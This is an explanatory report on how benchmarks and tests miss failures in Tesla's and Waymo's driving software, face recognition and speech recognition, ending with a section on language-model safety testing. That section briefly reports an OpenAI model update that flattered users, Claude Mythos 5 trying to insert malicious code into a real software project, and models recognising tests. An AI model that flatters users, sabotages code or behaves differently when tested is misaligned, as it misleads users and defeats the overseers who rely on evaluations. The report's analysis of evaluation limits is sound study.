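In April 2025 Tesla also announced "direct photon-counting", a way of processing the camera signal that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. When NHTSA wrote its summary, it did not know which cars had the updated system or when they had received it. Tesla also told NHTSA that it could not identify all relevant crashes uniformly because of limits in its data and labelling, so the true number may be higher than nine.

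NHTSA has since turned to how Tesla tested the software. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July with answers due by 12 August, asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test sets for the degradation detector. It also asks for the detector's alert threshold and its counts of true and false positives and negatives. With those counts, NHTSA could calculate the detector's overall sensitivity and specificity, but not separate figures for fog, glare and dust.

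Setting the detector's threshold involves the same tradeoff between missed detections and false alarms as in medical screening. A sensitive detector would often interrupt drivers when the cameras have a clear enough view, and drivers may learn to ignore it. NHTSA asks what increase in missed detections Tesla accepted to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

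In its letter, NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's public statements about FSD match what the system can do in testing and on the road. Tesla has posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and Elon Musk has posted that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has less reason to watch the road closely in fog, when the system most needs supervision.

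### Which failures could an image benchmark reveal?

Across the three cases, the software failed to detect some objects, misclassified others, and responded badly to others it had detected. More labelled images, or more varied ones, would help with only some of these failures.

| Failure | Stage | Could better test images reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla: vehicle ahead missed in poor visibility | Detection or tracking | Yes, if the detector missed it in individual images |
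| Uber: woman with a bicycle labelled "vehicle" or "other" | Classification | Yes, with enough similar people at night |
| Uber: earlier positions discarded when the label changed | Tracking and prediction | No, this needs sequences |
| Cruise: woman lost after the Nissan hit her | Classification and tracking | Partly, with images of people falling or lying on the road |
| Uber: braking suppressed for a second | Planning | No |
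| Cruise: frontal impact recorded as a side impact | Response to a collision | No, this needs simulated or staged collisions |
| Cruise: pulling over from the outermost lane | Planning and map | No |

A single overall score might hide even the failures that images could reveal. Suppose 2% of the pedestrians in a test set are pushing bicycles, and a detector finds half of them and 95% of everyone else. Its overall detection rate is 94.1%, less than one percentage point below its rate for everyone else. The same arithmetic applies to any small group, such as wheelchair users, and to rare weather. A useful benchmark would report each group and condition separately and include enough examples of each for a reliable estimate.

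The type of bad weather also matters. A classifier's score on ImageNet-C's artificial fog doesn't show how far away a car can detect a stopped lorry in real fog. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the maximum detection and classification distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. A driver or a planner can use these distances directly because they determine how much time is left to brake.

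A similar test could check whether the software detects that its view is poor. The test would need labels for view quality as well as for objects, and it would have to record how many seconds before a hazard the warning came. A detector that flags every foggy scene, but only when the car ahead is a few metres away, could have perfect sensitivity on still images yet warn the driver too late to help.

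Finding planning failures requires testing the whole system, on a closed track or in simulation, where the car's actions change what happens next, but someone still has to think of the situation to test. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the software should have been able to track a pedestrian through such an impact. Ordinary test driving was also very unlikely to produce one. After reviewing past driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*.

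## How can failures persist in a driving system with a good average record?

Some dangerous situations, like the Cruise collision in San Francisco, are so rare that a car can go into service with serious faults that test driving didn't reveal. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with far fewer injury crashes than people would have had. Yet its cars kept passing stopped school buses illegally, even after Waymo updated their software to prevent it. Such failures can persist alongside a good average because the average mostly reflects ordinary driving and excludes violations that don't cause a crash.

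### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that would have made such a record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

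p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 trials without a failure. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 failure-free trials.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made the same calculation for driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

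This test is hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. With one death, the upper bound on the death rate becomes 4.74/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

Waymo's total of close to 275 million miles doesn't mean it has passed, because its published figures combine deaths with serious injuries and the miles come from many versions of the software. Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting more common events, such as crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

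### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's latest analysis covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

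Waymo also breaks down its results for the 220.6 million miles up to March 2026 by city and type of crash. The counts in the table are calculated from its published reductions. The intervals are approximate and don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
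| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, so any serious objection has to be about how the comparison was made. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, although they published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and used crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA. They took the human crash rates from police records and adjusted them to reflect the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

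They also adjusted the injury crash rate for human drivers upward, because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be smaller but still large, about 73% instead of 82%.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. The human rates are averages over the whole day, although crashes are more common late at night. They include inattentive drivers and old cars, so an alert person in a new car would be a tougher standard. They also leave out freeways. Analysts have pointed out another limit, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

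The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police overall, but in Austin its rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's figures for Austin to March 2026 show 79% fewer injury crashes. Both results may be right, because Waymo's figures cover a later period and leave out crashes without injuries.

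Waymo's cars have very probably had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the city streets where Waymo operates. The advantage varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human figure (13 against 340), while rear-end crashes were 48% below (73 against 139). These counts don't include cases where a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

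### What a new city or a new software version does to the evidence

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same failure rate. A car that moves to another city encounters different junctions, weather and driving habits, so its failure rate in the old city may not predict its rate in the new one well. Waymo's page lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for three cities because its cars had had no such crashes there by March 2026. The table applies the rule to each city separately, with all rates per million miles.

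| City | Waymo miles | Human rate | Upper bound on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.23 | 0.56 |

In Los Angeles, the clean record is good evidence that the cars do better than people. In Atlanta, it is compatible with a rate more than twice the human one, because human drivers would have had only about one such crash over the same distance. The 215 million miles in the other four cities make such a high rate in Atlanta very unlikely, but the strength of that evidence depends on how similar the driving is, which the formula doesn't measure.

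Software changes make the same problem more frequent, because each version covers a limited number of miles before it is replaced. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, it estimated that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. The version under investigation had been in wide use since mid-September, and Waymo began replacing it on 5 November. At that rate, the fleet would have driven about 14 million miles in those seven weeks. Even if nobody died, those miles alone could not rule out a death rate twenty times that of human drivers.

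Engineers still count the miles driven before each update, and they are right to. If an update changes only how the car parks, its earlier record at junctions still counts. But engineers need to know which behaviour an update can affect, and that is difficult to work out in a large system. Waymo changed how its software predicted the movements of other road users, and its cars began to drive off from stopped school buses.

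### The school-bus recall

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on and off, and other drivers have to stop and wait. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of a fault it describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

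Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the company, the feature caused this behaviour only after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the path.

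The cars had detected the bus and were stopping or had stopped for it. The mistake arose in two later stages of the driving system, predicting what other vehicles would do and planning the response. There, the software prioritized getting out of the way over staying still.

In October Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in these events and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. After what it called "successful validation", it installed the new software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

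The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had counted 19 violations by then. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the district's lawyer, who wrote that five of them happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because installation wasn't finished until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

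On 24 November, NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Waymo filed the formal recall on 10 December, when the software was already installed.

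*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo also tested its software on the district's buses that month. Another violation followed on 12 January 2026, and by mid-month the district had counted 24.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The 12 January violation is the best documented of those after the update because the NTSB described it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear, dry morning in Austin, a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

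The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car set off again and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, so Waymo's claim to do better than people may well be true. But human drivers are a low standard here, and a car that stops and then leaves can be dangerous in its own way, because a child may take the stopped car as a sign that it is safe to cross. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports another Austin incident in which a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

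Perception may have contributed to the 12 January incident, since software that had identified the flashing lights with certainty would presumably not have needed human help. But the software had stopped the car and sent the right question to a human agent. The agent, who was the safeguard for uncertain cases, gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, including why the agent gave that answer.

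To a bystander, this looked the same as the previous autumn's violations, but the events inside the system were different. In the recall report's account, a car moves because its software calculates that it is blocking another vehicle. On 12 January, the car moved after a person had told it, in effect, that it had no reason to wait. The November update could have worked exactly as Waymo intended and still not have prevented the January incident.

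### Did the repair work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the update. The query is not a finding that the repair failed, and it will also examine what caused those later incidents.

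Violations could have become much rarer per mile after the update even though most of them happened then. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and the period afterwards was probably longer, with more cars on the road. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents...* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't calculate the rate before and after. The later incidents do show that the update didn't end the problem.

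Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses, had received no citations since March, and would answer NHTSA's questions (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Waymo's and the regulator's statements can both be true if the later incidents fell mainly between November and March. In that case, some further change in the spring may have achieved what the first update had not.

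A citation requires someone to record the violation and report it, so the number of citations is a minimum. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Applying the rule of three would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars have encountered since then. Miles are the wrong unit because cars drive almost all of them without encountering a stopped school bus. If there were no violations, the rule would put the upper limit on the true rate at 1% after 300 encounters and 0.01% after 30,000.

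### Why repairs miss the next failure

Engineers usually check a repair by replaying the situations that made it necessary. This check is needed, but like scoring a classifier on its training images, it shows only that the system now handles examples the engineers already had.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 hidden faults, and each is triggered by a different situation that occurs on average once in 100 million miles. In its first 10 million miles, the fleet will run into about 95 of them. The engineers repair all 95 perfectly, and every replay succeeds. The company can then truthfully report that it has fixed every known problem, but its failure rate has fallen by less than a tenth. In the next 10 million miles, the fleet will run into about 86 of the remaining 905 faults.

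Some faults are more common than others, and the common ones tend to turn up first, so early repairs help much more than this example suggests and later repairs help less. New versions can also introduce new faults, as the August release did. A growing fleet also encounters rare situations more often. At two million miles a week, a situation that arises once in 10 million miles comes up every five weeks.

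The size of the replay test also matters. If Waymo had replayed 300 encounters with school buses and the software had passed them all, its failure rate on such encounters could still have been 1%. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 stopped school buses a week would average ten violations a week. Even a very large replay test might have missed the January failure unless it included a remote worker giving the wrong answer.

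Waymo issued two further recalls in late November 2026, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers used hand signals to hold them. Waymo had fixed that software before filing the recall.

The other concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a June recall for a similar problem, in which cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. The autumn incidents may have been a new variant of the problem and not a failure of the June remedy, but California's motor vehicle department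 cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

Waymo has no final software fix for the closed lanes yet, and for now it has taken its cars off freeways nationwide. This protects road workers there whether or not engineers understand every way the software can fail. The Austin school district had asked for the same kind of protection a year earlier, when it wanted Waymo's cars off the streets while children were getting on and off buses.

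## Why do face and speech recognition work in some settings and fail in others?

Waymo dealt with closed freeway lanes by keeping its cars off freeways, so the software only had to work in conditions it could handle. Face recognition also works best in restricted conditions. Leading algorithms now rarely make mistakes at passport gates, where a traveller looks into a camera and the software compares two photographs. But face recognition searches of large police databases have contributed to more than a dozen known wrongful arrests in the United States. Speech recognition came close to professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls in 2017. Three years later, commercial systems made almost twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers, and a widely used newer model writes sentences when nobody is speaking.

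### Two photographs or ten million

Face verification compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. A face search compares one photograph with every photograph in a gallery. For both tasks, most systems use an algorithm that turns each face into a list of numbers, calculates a similarity score for two lists, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold the system's owner chooses. The false-match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that score above the threshold, and the miss rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that score below it.

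The system that beat the human score on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) in 2014 still got about 1.5% of pairs wrong. LFW is also too small to show that a false-match rate is very low. By the rule of three, a perfect score on the 3,000 different-person pairs in its standard test would show only that the rate is probably below about 0.1%.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs much larger tests on photographs that it keeps private. It usually sets the false-match rate at one in a million and reports how many true pairs an algorithm then misses. In August 2020 the best algorithms missed 0.25% to 0.35%, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE* reports that in March 2026 an algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 missed 1.08% of pairs of border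 photographs. Many of NIST's pictures are posed, which makes them easier than LFW's press photographs, but the algorithms have improved too. In the talk *Face Recognition: a solved problem?*, Grother (2026), who heads NIST's face tests, compares two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but two from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million different-person pairs would reach.

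A false-match rate of one in a million is excellent for checking a passport. In a search, the same small risk arises once for every photograph in the gallery. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns at least one false match is

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

where FMR is the false-match rate and N the number of people in the gallery.

| People in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
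|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 48,000 | 0.048 | 4.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

With ten million people in the gallery, a search returns ten wrong people on average. If it also returns the right person, about one match in eleven is correct. Cutting the chance of any false match in a search to one in a thousand would require raising the threshold until only one in ten billion pairs of different people passed it. The higher threshold would also cause the system to miss more true matches.

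Even a small gallery produces false matches if enough people walk past the camera. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the system will wrongly flag about five of them.

The formula is only a guide, because relatives look alike, so the comparisons aren't really independent, and Grother notes that some algorithms keep their false-alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. On good photographs, the best algorithms can keep both kinds of error low. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found while raising false alarms in 0.1% of searches.

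### From the boarding gate to the street

Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of pictures on which an algorithm can be expected to work. The strictest version he shows allows the head to turn or nod by only 5 degrees and tilt by 8. A picture may fall outside the envelope because the face is blurred, badly lit or partly covered. Not every benchmark includes such pictures. NIST (2018) tested searches on 26.6 million portraits and states that its results don't apply to border gates or video.

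NIST tests video separately. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, ran algorithms from 2024 on recordings that NIST had first used in 2015. The people in the recordings were walking about, and in most settings nobody had asked them to look at a camera.

| Setting | People in the gallery | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
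| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because NIST allowed one false match in total at the boarding gate and 200 at the arena. Within each row, though, the recordings are the same, so the gains come from better algorithms. Recognizing faces on a concourse in 2024 was easier than at a boarding gate in 2015. News footage remains hard because celebrities often appear side-on and the gallery pictures are also uncontrolled.

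Distance still limits face recognition. In a test with long lenses and cooperative people, algorithms could recognise faces at 300 metres even through turbulent air, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

Grother also put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with later pictures of himself. By 2026 leading algorithms ranked him first, with a high score, even when he was in full profile. They had done the same with sunglasses a few years earlier. They still failed on a few pictures. The test used one man's face and pictures he chose himself, so it shows what is possible but doesn't give an error rate.

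A poor picture can cause false matches as well as misses, which makes it more dangerous. Grother shows that when a face is only 32 by 24 pixels, a face recognition algorithm can give a high score to a different person. Turning the head also raises both error rates. If a system's owner uses good portraits to set the threshold for one false match in a million, a blurred security camera will therefore produce more than that, and the owner won't be able to tell from the scores.

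### Who gets falsely matched

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found higher false match rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young. The size of the difference depended heavily on the algorithm. The search algorithms with the smallest differences were also among the most accurate (NIST, 2019), so a system's owner can reduce the differences without giving up accuracy.

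The differences remain in more recent algorithms. One example in Grother's 2026 talk uses a single algorithm with a single threshold, set to give one false match in about 33,000 comparisons overall. It compares men aged 20 to 35 with other men born in the same country:

| Country of birth | False matches |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
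| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

In one search example, about one in 16 searches for East Asian women who weren't in the gallery returned another East Asian woman, compared with about one in 1,300 equivalent searches for East European men. Grother chose these examples to illustrate the problem, and other algorithms do better.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that false-match rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs. One possible cause is that the training data contains too few people from some groups. Grother observes that some Chinese algorithms have low false-match rates on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation. Missed matches depend mostly on the photography. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a fixed camera catches very tall or short people at an angle. A new algorithm may help reduce false matches, but reducing missed matches calls for an adjustable camera.

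A large gallery magnifies the difference between groups. Suppose a gallery holds 20,000 people from a group with a false-match rate of one in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with a rate of one in ten million, and that no one is falsely matched to someone in the other group. For each group, 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery would produce about 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second, so the first group would get 96% of the false matches despite making up a fifth of the gallery.

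The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for alleged shoplifters in its stores. Staff confronted customers over false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Federal regulators found thousands of false matches, at higher rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

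### Wrongful arrests

Police searches often use no similarity threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, say the eight most similar faces, and a person decides whether any of them is the suspect. One reason is that a threshold would hide some true matches. NIST (2019) found that in at least 5% of images, the true match scored too low to distinguish it from false ones. But without a threshold, the software returns eight faces even if the suspect isn't in the gallery. Grother describes its false-alarm rate in that case as 100%.

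The identification then depends on the reviewer, whose job is hard because the software has picked out, from millions, the strangers who look most like the suspect. Grother writes that algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or looking at members of a group they seldom see. A reviewer who agrees that the top candidate looks like the suspect adds little evidence, because the software chose the candidate for that resemblance.

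The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen. In several cases, easily available evidence contradicted the match:

- Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the surveillance footage was not.
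- Police arrested Richard Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. He told them that he had been more than 300 miles away, and was later cleared.
- Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in Kentucky in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota had no other evidence against her (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) makes the same criticism of the Florida arrests, where police treated a list of possible matches as grounds for arrest.

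We can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because nobody has published how many searches police make or how many lead to the right person, and a wrongful arrest becomes known only if someone discovers the mistake. The cases do show how a wrong match can put someone in jail. A more accurate algorithm would produce fewer bad candidates, but it couldn't help when the real suspect is missing from the gallery.

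The Florence Police Department's policy already allowed officers to use a match only as a lead, according to Osorio's complaint. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective go ahead, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also declined to give the detective immunity at this stage. The ruling doesn't decide whether the detective is liable, but it gives officers a personal reason to look for other evidence.

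### Parity on the telephone

Speech researchers measure accuracy with the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words the speakers said.

Microsoft's 2016 claim of human parity in speech recognition rested on leads of 0.3 percentage points or less in word error rate. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), IBM researchers measured human error again on the same telephone calls. On Switchboard, where strangers talk, their transcribers got 5.1% of words wrong and IBM's system got 5.5% wrong. On CallHome, where friends and relatives talk, the error rates were 6.8% for the transcribers and 10.3% for the system. The researchers concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

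The IBM paper gives two reasons why its system made more errors on CallHome than on Switchboard. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, 36 also appear in the training recordings, so the system had been trained on most of the test voices. The retinal photographs had a similar problem, with the same patients appearing in both training and test sets. Nearly all the training calls were also conversations between strangers, which made CallHome an unfamiliar kind of speech. People transcribing the calls had no such specialised training, and their error rose much less from Switchboard to CallHome.

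*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on a wider range of speakers, using interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary can't explain it. The researchers traced it to how the systems handled the sound of the speech. Even the 19% error rate is more than three times the rate on Switchboard, although the two aren't directly comparable because the recording conditions differed.

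### Words that nobody said

OpenAI trained Whisper, which it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of varied recordings in many languages. Whisper handles unfamiliar accents and noise much better than earlier systems did, and many products use it. But when a recording contains only music, a door slamming or the hum of an empty room, it often outputs a fluent sentence that nobody said, a fault the telephone tests were not designed to find.

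*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains how Whisper hallucinates transcripts. Whisper produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the audio and the text so far. The same part of the model estimates whether anyone is speaking. When the audio contains little speech, a likely-sounding sentence can still receive a high probability and override that estimate.

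Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, tested Whisper on clips deliberately chosen to contain no speech. Whisper large-v3 invented text for 86.88% of them, and the smaller version did so for 72.63%. The rate in ordinary conversation is far lower.

An ordinary speech benchmark can fail to reveal that a system invents words. Word error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined for a silent clip. In a recording with speech, an invented word counts the same as any other error. If Whisper adds a 12-word sentence about a drug to the transcript of a 1,500-word medical consultation, the error rate rises by 0.8 percentage points, the same as if it had left out "um" twelve times.

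*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that Whisper invents text more often for people who pause for longer, as people with the language disorder aphasia often do. It warns that the problem may spread, because developers train other models on Whisper's transcripts. However, *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that Distil-Whisper, one of these models, invents less text than the original on long recordings.

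Researchers have considerably reduced how often Whisper invents text from audio that contains no speech. *Calm-Whisper* retrains a few of the model's components, which cuts invented text by over 80% without reducing accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues adjust the model's internal signals as it runs, which lowers the rate for large-v3 to 27.33% but slightly reduces accuracy. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found that certain invented phrases recur, so they delete those phrases from the finished transcript. This filter takes little compute, but it can't catch new phrases and may delete a listed one that someone actually said.

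### What the working settings share

At a passport gate, the traveller stands close to a camera in good light and wants to be recognised. The software only has to compare the traveller's face with one reference photograph, and if it fails, an officer checks the passport. With a miss rate of 1%, about three passengers on a flight of 300 would need that check, which takes a minute or so each. Dictation on a phone is similar because the speaker holds the microphone, sees the words appear and corrects any mistakes.

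The searches behind the wrongful arrests had almost none of these advantages. The suspect had not posed, the gallery could hold millions of people, and the suspect might not have been among them. Automatic transcription of a conversation between doctor and patient has some of the advantages. The microphone may be good, but two people talk, fall silent and move about, and a doctor who reads the notes a week later can't spot an invented sentence unless the clinic has kept the recording.

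Face recognition depends less on people's cooperation than it used to, because better algorithms have removed much of the difficulty with turned heads, sunglasses, shadows and people who never look at the camera. Differences in accuracy between demographic groups also come partly from the algorithm, and a buyer can reduce them by choosing a better one. Invented text in speech transcripts also seems to be a problem with the model, since retraining removes most of it.

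Other limits have little to do with how good the model is. Identical twins, about 0.7% of Americans, may look too similar to tell apart. Children's faces change quickly. In a search of 1.6 million border photographs, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose reference picture was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. More recent reference photographs would reduce these misses more than a newer algorithm would. A face image of 32 by 24 pixels may not contain enough detail to identify anyone, and no algorithm can find a suspect whose photograph isn't in the gallery.

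The fallback isn't much use unless it is independent of the software. A second person who looks at the same two photographs is checking a resemblance that the algorithm has already found and probably measured better. An officer who asks where Dillon was that day, or whether the carjacker was pregnant, uses information that the similarity score doesn't contain.

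## Do tests of today's AI models for safe behaviour have the same weaknesses?

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, also use tests to decide whether a model is ready for release. Some of these tests have failed in ways similar to perception benchmarks. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, although most of its checks had looked good. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of anything so severe. The comparison with perception has limits because a language model, unlike an ordinary image classifier, can follow a rule stated in words and can recognise a test.

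### Three claims and their errors

When a developer reports test results for a new model, it is usually making one of three claims:

- The model has a useful ability, such as fixing bugs in software.
- The model lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network.
- The model reliably behaves as intended, for example by keeping to the limits of its task.

Perception systems usually scored higher on tests than they did in use. With language models, a weak test can give a score that is too high or too low, depending on what it measures, but either error makes the model look safer than it is. Tests of dangerous abilities underestimate the model when the tasks don't bring out everything it can do, and a test of behaviour gives too good a score if it leaves out the situations in which the model would misbehave.

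Tests of useful abilities can score models too high or too low, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, had both errors. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was no longer a useful measure of leading models. Some of the problems had been in models' training data, which raises scores. Many of the automated checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions.

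If the checks for 10% of the problems accept only solutions that match some detail the problem statement never mentions, a model that works from the statement alone can hardly score above 90%. A higher score would suggest that the model had memorized the published solutions. Agreement with wrong labels revealed a similar problem in the best ImageNet classifiers.

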